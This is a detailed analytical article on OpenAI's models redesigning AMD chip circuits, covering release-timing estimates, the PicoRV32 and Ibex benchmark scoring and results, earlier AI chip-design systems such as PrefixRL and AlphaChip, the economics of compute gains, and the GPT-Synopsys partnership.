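The models' work probably began no earlier than mid-June 2026, so the tape-out came between then and 18 November. The table combines an early tape-out with the fastest of the durations above, and a late tape-out with the slowest:

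| | Early and fast | Late and slow |
|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| First packaged chips at AMD | December 2026 | May 2027 |
| First shipments or launch | July 2027 | August 2028 |

The early case is optimistic because an August tape-out would have left only about two months to find, check and lay out the changes, and the seven-month interval taken from the MI455X excludes that chip's first weeks in the laboratory. Outsiders could therefore start measuring a new GPU in the summer of 2027 at the earliest, and more likely late that year or in 2028. A revised version of an existing GPU could arrive sooner, perhaps in the spring of 2027, because the package, the circuit boards and most of the software would already exist.

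These dates fit AMD's plan to release the MI500 series in 2027, but they don't identify the design because other products could have a similar schedule. No tape-out has been reported for the CPU changes, so there is no date from which to estimate their release. AMD's roadmap lists another 2-nanometre server processor, Verano, for 2027 and Zen 7 CPUs for 2028.

AMD will be able to test the circuits much earlier than its customers, possibly before the end of 2026. As with Jalapeño's bring-up, those tests can't measure the savings unless AMD also manufactures the old circuits. AMD could do that cheaply by putting both versions of a block on a test chip, but neither company has reported such a test.

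### What a buyer could observe

Buyers will be able to measure the finished GPU's speed and power consumption and compare its price with its predecessor's. But they won't be able to isolate the effect of the models' changes, because they can't buy the same GPU without them, and a new generation differs from the last in too many other ways. For example, AMD reports that the MI455X processes 34 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write) as the MI355X in one test. If rewritten circuits had made a chip like that 3% faster, it would still have processed 33 times as many tokens without them.

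A power saving may not reduce the chip's power consumption. Data-centre GPUs usually run up to a fixed power limit, so AMD could use the saving to raise the clock speed instead. But a faster clock needs a higher voltage. If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the frequency, switching power grows with the cube of the frequency, so a 1.4% saving in the whole chip's power would allow a clock only about 0.5% faster.

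Specialist firms can open a chip and photograph its layers, so they could compare the area of a recognizable block with that of the same block in an older GPU. This comparison works best if both chips use the same manufacturing process. It could not separate the models' changes from any changes AMD's engineers made to the block.

Outsiders would have their best chance of detecting a difference in power consumption if AMD revised a GPU already on sale, because the two versions would be mostly identical. But even chips of the same design vary, because manufacturing isn't perfectly uniform. If their power consumption typically varied by 5% around the average, a tester would need about 100 chips of each version to detect a 1.4% difference with reasonable confidence. Cloud companies with thousands of GPUs could make that comparison, provided AMD told them which other circuits it had changed.

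## How well do successive OpenAI models redesign open-source processors?

AMD's circuit code is secret, so outsiders can't test whether a newer model does better on the same blocks. OpenAI's announcement also covers tests on two open-source processors, whose code anyone can download. These tests compare five models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, on the same work, and OpenAI presents them as a measure of how well its models can design chips end to end.

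### PicoRV32 and Ibex

PicoRV32 and Ibex both use the RISC-V instruction set, whose specification is public and free to use, so anyone can design a processor for it. An instruction set defines the commands a processor understands, such as "add these two numbers", but not the circuits that carry them out. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、自社AIで半導体の回路設計を改良 AMDの主力GPU設計で最大14％向上* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes both as complete 32-bit cores for small devices. PicoRV32 is meant for FPGAs (reconfigurable chips), and Ibex is the embedded core of OpenTitan, an open-source project for security chips.

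PicoRV32's designer wanted a tiny core with a fast clock and accepted that instructions would take about four clock cycles on average. Ibex fetches the next instruction while it executes the current one, so most simple instructions take one cycle.

A model therefore has a lot of room to increase the number of instructions PicoRV32 executes per second. A pipeline that overlaps instructions could bring the core close to one instruction per cycle, nearly four times its original rate. On Ibex, a gain of that size would require a core that executes several instructions at once or a much faster clock.

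### The two tasks and the score

In the first task, the model receives the core's existing RTL and has to raise its throughput, the number of instructions the core executes per second. In the second, it receives written requirements and a template that shows how the core connects to its surroundings. The model chooses how data moves through the core and how many pipeline stages to use. Both tasks have the same correctness check and throughput goal.

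OpenAI gave the models several token budgets, which limit how much text a model can use in one run. The two tasks together produced 9,881 scored runs. OpenAI scored each design as follows:

1. A simulator checks whether the core produces the right outputs. If it doesn't, the design scores 0.
2. A design that takes up more than 16 times the area of the original core also scores 0.
3. OpenAI runs the remaining designs on programs that the model has not seen and measures the instructions per cycle (IPC).
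4. It multiplies the geometric mean of these IPC values by the highest clock frequency that the design could reach. 雷峰网 reports that this frequency is an estimate from Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool.
5. It divides the result by that of the best design, which therefore scores 1.

For a design that passes the first two steps, this gives

score = (geometric mean of IPC × frequency) / (the same product for the best design).

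The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. With this kind of mean, a 10% improvement counts equally on a slow program and on a fast one. The following table uses invented numbers for four runs and three hidden programs:

| Design | IPC on the three programs | Geometric mean | Clock | Instructions per second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short pipeline | 0.90, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60 | 500 MHz | 300 million | 0.75 |
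| Longer pipeline | 0.80, 0.48, 0.29 | 0.48 | 600 MHz | 288 million | 0.72 |
| Two instructions at once | 1.25, 0.80, 0.51 | 0.80 | 500 MHz | 400 million | 1.00 |
| Wrong output | – | – | – | – | 0 |

The longer pipeline has a 20% faster clock but a lower score, because it loses more cycles whenever a jump in the program forces the core to discard instructions it has already started. The average score is 0.62 over all four runs, or 0.82 without the failed run.

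The hidden programs make it harder for a model to raise its score by tuning the core to the test. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that a processor called Frostbite had 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simpler core in tests before manufacturing. On the 15 workloads without AI tuning, the ratio was 3.83, about a sixth lower.

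### Results

The published comparison uses a budget of about 112,000 tokens per run:

| | PicoRV32 | Ibex |
|---|---|---|
| Improving existing RTL | GPT-6.2 Astra first, with about twice GPT-6 Astra's score | GPT-6.2 Astra first |
| Building from a specification | GPT-6.2 Astra above 0.7 | GPT-6.2 Astra about 0.75 |

GPT-6.1 Sol also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on both cores when improving existing RTL. All five models scored higher on both cores when building from a specification than when editing existing RTL. GPT-6.2 Astra scored just over 0.7 for a new design, so its score for editing PicoRV32 was lower than that. GPT-6 Astra's editing score was half of GPT-6.2 Astra's, so it was probably below 0.4. The press accounts don't give the other scores.

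The difference on PicoRV32 is probably too large to be due to chance. Five models, two tasks and two cores make 20 combinations, so an even split would give each about 490 runs across all budgets. If 100 of those used the 112,000-token budget, their average score would usually be accurate to within 0.1, and often much better. But these are only two cores, and the results could differ on a third.

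The score on PicoRV32 could have doubled because GPT-6.2 Astra failed less often, even if its working cores were no faster. Suppose failed runs score zero and every design that passes the checks scores 0.8. A model that succeeds in four runs out of ten averages 0.32, and one that succeeds in eight averages 0.64. Publishing the share of failed runs would show how much of the improvement came from fewer failures and how much from better circuits.

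The scores also don't show how much faster the new cores are than the original ones, because the scale runs from zero to the best design. A model that returned PicoRV32 unchanged should pass the checks and get some points. An average of 0.7 would mean 3.5 times the original's throughput if the original scored 0.2, but only 1.4 times if it scored 0.5.

### Comparing the models at equal budgets

The models' names are a poor guide to their size. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. But Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, treats GPT-5.6 Sol as GPT-6 Astra's predecessor in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be a lead over a model with a different role. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra is more direct.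 Artificial Analysis published its tests of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI published the doubled PicoRV32 score eleven weeks later.

Giving each model the same number of tokens favours models that use fewer tokens for the same work. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's coding tests. If the same ratio holds for circuit design, GPT-6 Astra can do about three times as much work within the 112,000-token limit. A higher score may then come from more attempts to find and repair faults, as well as from better ideas.

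The same number of tokens also costs more with GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis lists at $50 per million output tokens, compared with $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the whole budget went on output, one run would cost $5.60 with GPT-6 Astra and $2.24 with GPT-5.6 Sol, so five runs with the older model would cost the same as two with the newer one.

This matters because chip designers keep the best attempt that passes their checks. A model that succeeds in 40% of its runs has a 92% chance of at least one success in five runs. An average that counts every failure as zero therefore understates what a team could get from a weaker model, as long as the team's checks reject the failures.

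### Why new designs scored higher than edited ones

雷峰网 attributes the difference to the constraints of the old code. A model that edits an existing core has to work within that core's way of storing state, executing instructions and controlling their order, whereas a model that starts from a specification can plan the pipeline and the arithmetic units together.

These constraints are strong in PicoRV32. Its control logic moves each instruction through a series of steps, and many of its registers serve different purposes in different steps. A pipeline works on several instructions at once, so each needs its own registers, and the core must detect when an instruction needs a result that an earlier one has not finished calculating. Adding this to the existing control logic can be harder than writing a new core, because a mistake in any changed part can make the design fail.

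Both tasks had the same goal, so a model given the old RTL could have ignored it and written a new core. The lower scores suggest that the models often stayed too close to the existing code. They may also have used much of their token budget reading it. PicoRV32's main file has about 3,000 lines, so at ten tokens per line, reading it once takes about 30,000 tokens. That is more than a quarter of the 112,000-token budget, if the budget includes text that the model reads.

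According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says that starting afresh also meant the new designs could leave out features of the original cores that matter little for throughput in the test programs, such as performance counters and some additional instructions. A performance counter records figures such as the number of cycles a program has taken. An additional instruction may need its own arithmetic circuit and another input on the selector that picks each cycle's result. If that selector is on the critical path, leaving the instruction out allows a faster clock. A simpler core also gives the model fewer opportunities to make mistakes.

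OpenAI thinks these omissions may explain part of the difference in scores but has not reported how much. One way to find out would be to add the missing features to the best new designs and score them again.

The comparison between the tasks also depends on which reference throughput the scores are divided by. 日本時事新聞 describes the reference as the highest throughput achieved "under the same conditions" (同じ条件で), which could mean one reference per core, shared across tasks, or a separate one for each task. Suppose the best edited core executes 500 million instructions per second and the best new one 400 million. With separate references, edited cores that average 250 million would score 0.5 and new ones that average 240 million would score 0.6, so the new designs would score higher despite being slightly slower. With a single reference, the higher scores do mean higher average throughput.

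### How far the results carry over to AMD's work

The tests measure whether a model can reorganize a pipeline without breaking the circuit, a skill that redesigning AMD's blocks also requires. The results are good evidence that OpenAI's newer models do this better than its older ones.

These results are much weaker evidence for the size of the gains on AMD's GPU, where gains of up to 14% came from blocks that engineers had already refined. PicoRV32's designer gave up throughput to keep the core small, and OpenAI's test lets the models undo that choice. If a new core doubled the throughput but took up eight times the area and used four times the power, its score in OpenAI's test would double. Its performance divided by power and area would fall to a sixteenth of the original's. AMD would have no use for such a rewrite in a circuit that it repeats hundreds of times on a chip.

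The area limit also makes the frequency estimates less certain. A core with 16 times the area is about four times as wide, so a wire across it is about four times as long. Estimating the frequency before layout is therefore likely to produce the largest errors for the biggest designs.

Because OpenAI used Yosys, an open-source tool, its scores may also include credit for improvements that a commercial tool would make by itself. *ARES* and the AMD work avoided this problem by using a commercial tool.

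The correctness requirements also differ. A redesigned processor core may finish an instruction in fewer cycles, as long as programs still get the right results and the connection to memory still works. A block inside AMD's GPU often has to keep its exact timing, which rules out many of the changes that raise the score on PicoRV32. The small cores are also complete designs, so the model has access to almost everything that affects them, whereas the reason for a strange-looking register in a GPU may lie in a neighbouring block.

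A newer model might still find changes in AMD's blocks that an older one missed. But a doubled score on PicoRV32 doesn't predict a doubled gain on a GPU multiplier, which has far less room for improvement.

### OpenAI's proposals for a stricter test

OpenAI suggests three changes that would bring the tests closer to production work. Requiring the features that new designs can now omit would make the comparison between editing a design and starting from scratch fairer. Tightening the area limit would stop a model from raising throughput by making the core much larger. Checking the timing after place and route would replace the estimated frequency with one that accounts for wire delay.

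These cores are small enough to make laying out thousands of designs feasible, though it would take a lot of computing time. If each layout took an hour, 100 machines could process all 9,881 runs in just over four days, and designs that failed the earlier checks wouldn't need a layout.

TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* reports that the startup Verkor.io used its AI agent, Design Conductor, to take a comparable core from specification to finished layout in 12 hours. The core, VerCore, has a five-stage pipeline and a clock speed of 1.48 gigahertz.

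Verkor's results also depended heavily on how the requirements were worded. When the specification set no target for cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a core that was much slower at jumps and at passing results from one instruction to the next. When the specification included a target, the agent counted cycles in its own tests and met it. OpenAI's stricter test would likewise need precise requirements that the model can measure itself.

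None of the three proposals includes a limit on power, so a model could raise its score with circuits that fit a tight area limit but switch far more often. AMD's engineers would have to reject many of those designs for a GPU with a fixed power limit.

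## How new is this, and how much could it speed up AI development?

AI-designed circuits were in commercial chips years before OpenAI's work with AMD. Nvidia put them into a GPU it introduced in 2022, Google has used AI to lay out several generations of its own AI chips, and Synopsys has sold an AI-based optimizer to chip companies since 2020. These systems changed different things, and their makers measured the results differently.

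### Nvidia's adders

*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network trained at Nvidia to design adders. A fast adder has to work out the carry into every bit, and it can combine the carry information from neighbouring bits in any grouping. With four inputs, a chain uses three operations and takes three steps, while a parallel arrangement uses four operations but takes only two steps. A 32-bit adder has 465 places where a designer can include or omit an intermediate operation, which gives up to 2⁴⁶⁵ arrangements, though not all of them work.

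The network learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. It started from a standard adder and added or removed one operation at a time. After each step, a synthesis tool built the circuit for four delay targets, and the network received a reward for any reduction in area or delay. Synthesizing one 64-bit adder took up to 36 seconds on average, and a training run needed at least 100,000 steps. A single process would have taken about six weeks, so Roy and colleagues ran 192 in parallel.

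The best 32-bit adders had 16.0% less area than earlier designs with the same delay, and the best 64-bit adders had 30.2% less. Roy and colleagues trained the network with open-source tools and a 45-nanometre cell library, but some of its adders also beat those from a commercial tool in an 8-nanometre library. They did not optimize power, because simulating it at every step would have taken too much computing. They also assumed that all input bits arrive at the same time, which is often untrue inside a processor.

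Nvidia reports that its Hopper GPU architecture contains nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. The circuits are small. If each had 3,000 transistors, together they would make up about 0.05% of the 80 billion transistors in the H100, the best-known Hopper chip. Nvidia has not published how much these circuits improved the whole GPU.

Nvidia has since extended its use of AI to five stages of chip design, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. One is the layout of standard cells. Nvidia has to redesign 2,500 to 3,000 cells whenever it moves to a new manufacturing process, and a reinforcement-learning system now does much of this work. Language models trained on decades of internal documents help the engineers.

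### Google's layouts and the dispute over them

Google's AlphaChip works at a later step than PrefixRL. It places the memories and other large components within a block without changing the logic. Google uses it for its own AI chips, the tensor processing units (TPUs). Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of the TPU v5e with 3.2% less wire on average than Google's human designers, and 25 blocks of Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, with 6.2% less. Google manufactured these chips in large numbers.

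Shorter wires usually reduce delay and power, but cutting wire length by 6% does not necessarily cut either by 6%. Researchers have argued about whether AlphaChip is better than older methods. Google first described it in a 2020 preprint, then reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it produced layouts in less than six hours that matched or beat those of human experts. In 2023 a team led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, compared Google's published code with other methods. The code usually did worse than a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the good ones. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, argued that the *Nature* paper left out too much information to support its conclusions.

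Google's researchers replied in late 2024 that Kahng's team had not run the method as the paper described it. They said the team had skipped pre-training, in which the network first trains on other blocks, had used far less computing power and had stopped the training too early. They also pointed to the TPUs that Google had manufactured with AlphaChip's layouts. *Nature* examined the paper and published an addendum, but did not retract it.

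Google's reply weakens the 2023 comparison, since a method that learns from experience should be tested with that experience. But the manufactured TPUs show only that the layouts were good enough to use, not that a strong conventional tool with the same computing time would have done worse. AMD's result is similarly limited. OpenAI compared its rewrites with the existing blocks, and neither company has reported what a conventional optimizer could have achieved on them with the same amount of computing.

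### Tool settings and TPU arithmetic

Synopsys's DSO.ai, launched in 2020, also doesn't change the RTL. Synthesis and layout tools have many settings, such as how much to prioritize timing over area, and the best combination differs from block to block. DSO.ai runs the tools repeatedly and uses reinforcement learning to choose the next settings to try. Synopsys reported 100 commercial tape-outs with it by early 2023. The memory maker SK hynix reported 15% less cell area on one project, but the whole chip shrank by only 5%.

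AMD already uses AI tools from Synopsys, ranging from reinforcement learning to assistants for engineers. In a statement published by Synopsys (2026), AMD executive Brian Amick credits them with shortening design time. If AMD had used such tools on the blocks that OpenAI's models later rewrote, the gains of up to 14% came on top of earlier AI optimization.

The closest precedent for the AMD work is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which general-purpose Gemini models propose changes to code and an automatic test selects the best. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had rewritten a highly optimized TPU circuit for matrix multiplication in Verilog (SystemVerilog's predecessor), removing unnecessary bits from the circuit. Google's engineers verified the change and put it into an upcoming TPU.

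Google published no percentage for this change. According to its technical paper on AlphaEvolve, synthesis tools used later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the rewrite may have saved nothing on the finished chip. Still, it correctly improved a mature circuit, which few people would have expected from a language model a couple of years earlier.

A year later, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, according to Google DeepMind (2026). Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, described one of its circuits as so "counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next generation of TPUs. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data a cache should discard. Earlier work of this kind had taken people months. Google again gave no PPA figures.

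### What is new in the AMD work

| System | What the AI changed | Published result | Manufactured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefixRL (Nvidia) | Structure of adders | Up to 30.2% less area at equal delay, after synthesis | Yes, nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits in Hopper |
| AlphaChip (Google) | Positions of large components | 3.2% to 6.2% less wire on average | Yes, in several TPU generations |
| DSO.ai (Synopsys) | Settings of the design tools | 15% less cell area and a 5% smaller chip in one project | Yes, 100 tape-outs by early 2023 |
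| AlphaEvolve (Google) | Code of TPU circuits | No percentage | Built into TPU designs |
| OpenAI's models with AMD | Code of GPU and CPU blocks | Up to 14% better PPA | Some GPU changes sent to the factory |

The AMD result is new because it combines three things: general-purpose models did the work, the circuits belonged to another company and had been refined for years, and the models improved several blocks in both a GPU and a CPU. PrefixRL, by contrast, can design only circuits with the structure of an adder. A general-purpose model had improved a commercial circuit before, and the AMD result doesn't have the largest percentage in the table.

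Working on another company's design is harder than working on one's own. Google's engineers know their TPU and can build a test for each circuit they give to AlphaEvolve. OpenAI's models had to improve code that other people had written, using conventions unfamiliar to OpenAI's engineers. If the models can do that at AMD, they can probably do it at other chip companies too, without a new research project for each kind of circuit. It is hard to judge how varied the work was without more details about AMD's blocks, since rewriting twenty multipliers would show less range than rewriting a multiplier, a scheduler and a cache controller.

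### From better chips to better models

OpenAI's interest in chips goes beyond selling a service to AMD. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer describes a loop in which better technology lowers costs, lower costs bring in more business, and the income pays for the next round of technology (Friar, 2026). Applied to circuits, the loop is that models improve chips, the chips deliver more computing per watt and per dollar, and the additional computing helps make better models.

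The evidence for the first link is good, but a 14% gain in one block may improve the whole chip by only 1% or 2%.

The second link depends on which quantity improved. Suppose a GPU and its share of the rack cost $50,000 and last five years, or $10,000 a year. At 2 kilowatts and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds about $1,400 a year. Suppose also that the silicon dies with the GPU's logic account for a tenth of the purchase price. If a full 14% gain applied to the whole GPU, the cost of a computation would fall as follows:

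| What improves by 14% | Fall in cost per computation |
|---|---|
| Speed, at the same price and power | 12.3% |
| Power, at the same speed | 1.7% |
| Area of the logic dies, if AMD passes on the saving | 1.2% |

These prices are only illustrative, but the order would be the same for most data-centre GPUs, because the hardware costs far more than the electricity and the dies are only part of the hardware's cost. The buyer also pays for memory, packaging, networking and AMD's profit.

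Saving power matters more when a data centre can't get more of it. If each GPU used 14% less power, the same supply could run 16% more GPUs. OpenAI's agreement with AMD is for 6 gigawatts rather than a number of chips, so better efficiency would increase how much computing OpenAI gets from it. If computing per watt rose by 3% across the whole system, 6 gigawatts would provide as much computing as 6.18 gigawatts would have before.

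But power is only one of the limits on supply. The number of GPUs that can go into service is roughly

GPUs = the smallest of (wafer area ÷ area per GPU), (memory supply ÷ memory per GPU) and (power supply ÷ power per GPU).

Suppose there are enough wafers for 1.2 million GPUs, enough memory for 1 million and enough power for 1.1 million. If the dies were 14% smaller, there would be enough wafers for about 1.4 million GPUs, but memory would still limit production to 1 million. Packaging capacity, data-centre construction and money can also limit supply, and smaller circuits do little to ease those limits.

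The second link is weaker still because a GPU with the new circuits is unlikely to reach customers before the summer of 2027, and even then it will join a large stock of older machines. Friar lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Cerebras and others alongside AMD as sources of OpenAI's chips and computing. If the new GPUs made up a fifth of OpenAI's computing and the new circuits made them 3% better, OpenAI would gain 0.6% overall.

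Software can deliver a gain of that size much sooner. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources without new chips. According to StorageNewsletter, OpenAI and AMD's joint software work extends to ROCm, AMD's software for running programs on its GPUs. This work can also help GPUs already in data centres.

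In the third link, a few per cent more computing makes little difference to a model. OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020 that a language model's prediction error is roughly inversely proportional to the 0.05th power of the computing used to train it, so 14% more computing would reduce the error by about 0.7%. OpenAI could also use the extra computing to run more experiments, which might matter more than a slightly longer training run, or to serve customers. Friar expects lower costs to increase demand, an effect known as Jevons paradox, so customers may use much of the extra computing. That would help the models indirectly, through revenue.

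Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much of each gain comes back in the next round. Call that fraction r. If a first round improves chips by 3% and each later round adds r times the gain of the one before, the total approaches

3% / (1 − r).

With r = 0.1 the total is 3.3%, and with r = 0.5 it is 6%. The gains grow from round to round only if r is greater than 1. Nobody has published a measurement of r for chip design, but a few per cent more computing has only a small effect, which suggests that r is well below 1 for this route alone. OpenAI's models are also improving quickly for many other reasons, though, so later rounds of chip work may still bring larger gains.

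### Nineteen days of falling costs

The cost of getting a given result from AI is already falling very fast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a full 14% improvement meant 14% more computing for the same money, it would equal

365 × ln(1.14) / ln(13) ≈ 19 days

of that trend. Smaller and more realistic gains equal even less:

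| Gain in computing per dollar | Equivalent time on the trend |
|---|---|
| 14% | 19 days |
| 4.4% | 6 days |
| 1.4% | 2 days |

A better circuit makes the same computation cheaper, but Epoch AI's figure covers everything that lowers the cost of reaching the same score, including smaller models that do as well as older large ones, better training, more efficient software, new chips and lower prices. In an example from Friar that needs no new chip, GPT-5.6 Sol used 54% fewer output tokens than another leading model on a set of coding tests. If tokens from both models cost the same, that difference alone would equal about 110 days of the trend.

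The comparison understates the value of a chip gain in one respect. The 13-fold fall applies to a fixed level of ability, so it doesn't mean that training the next frontier model gets 13 times cheaper each year. A more efficient GPU reduces the cost of both old and new models, and the saving remains when the software improves. For a company that spends $10 billion on computing, getting 14% more computing per dollar would be worth about $1.2 billion. Even a 1.4% gain would be worth nearly $140 million, far more than the rewriting probably cost.

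### Repeated gains and shorter design cycles

Repeated rewrites would matter more than a single round. If the models could improve a whole GPU by 14% every five months, that would be 37% a year. Combined with AMD's historical efficiency gains of at most about 41% a year, this would almost double efficiency every year. This is an upper limit, because 14% was the best result for any single block. A gain of 37% a year would still equal only about 45 days of Epoch AI's trend.

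Releasing chips sooner could matter more. By AMD's estimate, the efficiency of its AI racks has recently doubled about once a year. At that pace, bringing a new generation to market one month earlier is worth about as much as making it 6% more efficient. Ten weeks would be worth about 14%. A rewrite that makes a GPU 3% more efficient therefore isn't worthwhile if it delays the product by more than about two weeks.

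The advantage grows if every generation takes less time. If each generation is twice as efficient as the last, efficiency grows eightfold in three years when a new one arrives every 12 months, and sixteenfold when one arrives every nine months. A single 14% gain would raise the eightfold improvement only to about ninefold.

However, rewriting RTL faster would not be enough. Much of the improvement between generations comes from new manufacturing processes and faster memory, which are developed on their own schedules, and each chip still takes months to make. AI would have to shorten the design work before manufacturing, including verification and layout. OpenAI credits its models with helping to get Jalapeño, its own AI chip, from design to production in nine months, but no one knows how long the same team would have taken without them.

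Cheaper design could also lead to more kinds of chip. A company that can't justify a team of hundreds for a specialized processor might be able to justify a team of thirty. A chip made for one type of work can be several times as efficient at it as a general-purpose chip, which is a far larger gain than anyone could get by refining the circuits of an existing GPU.

### GPT-Synopsys

OpenAI plans to offer its chip-design methods to other companies through GPT-Synopsys, a specialized model it is developing with Synopsys. The two companies announced it on 30 September 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI published the AMD results. Design & Reuse's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys* has the full announcement.

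Until now, companies have mostly connected general-purpose models to EDA tools and left the models to work out how to use them. GPT-Synopsys is meant to learn to run the tools, interpret their reports and decide what to change next, as an expert engineer would. OpenAI is licensing Synopsys's tools for this training. The companies have not published the training method, but chip design suits reinforcement learning because the tools can automatically check the timing and correctness of each attempt.

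An engineer will be able to give the model a goal, such as reducing a block's power or fixing its remaining timing violations. The model will then run the tools, change the design and repeat until it has a verified result for the engineer to review. Its planned tasks range from the circuit code to the layout of billions of transistors, according to 蕃新聞's *AI加速晶片開發* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hopes this will cut weeks or months from the design process.

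OpenAI pays Synopsys a subscription fee while the model learns to use the tools. When customers later use GPT-Synopsys to improve their chips, the two companies share the revenue. Customers buy the model, computing and tool licences as one package. A model that tries hundreds of versions of a block needs far more tool runs than an engineer who tries five, and buying separate licences for those runs could make the search too expensive. Sassine Ghazi, Synopsys's chief executive, expects the arrangement to add to the company's existing business rather than replace it.

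GPT-Synopsys will run on OpenAI's servers, so chip companies will have to send some of their most valuable secrets there. Design & Reuse reports that the service encrypts customer data in storage and in transit, and that customers can control who has access to the data and how long the service keeps it. OpenAI and Synopsys also promise not to train the model on this data. If they did, the model could learn a trick from one company's GPU and suggest it to a competitor. But the promise also means the model can't learn from the industry's most refined circuits unless their owners agree separately.

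Several leading chip companies, not named in the announcement, are already trying out the technology. If many of them adopt it, AMD will lose some of the advantage of having worked with OpenAI early. A 3% gain on every new AI chip would affect AI development more than the same gain on AMD's chips alone, because OpenAI and its competitors buy computing from many suppliers.

Ghazi says that the model's output must pass sign-off in Synopsys's conventional tools, which calculate timing and check the layout without a language model. Human engineers then review and approve the result. These steps protect the chip from the model's mistakes, but they also limit how much time the model can save. If an engineer needs half a day to review each change, 200 changes take 100 working days. Teams will probably use the tools to reject most candidates first, so that engineers review only the few that still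 bring a clear gain after layout.
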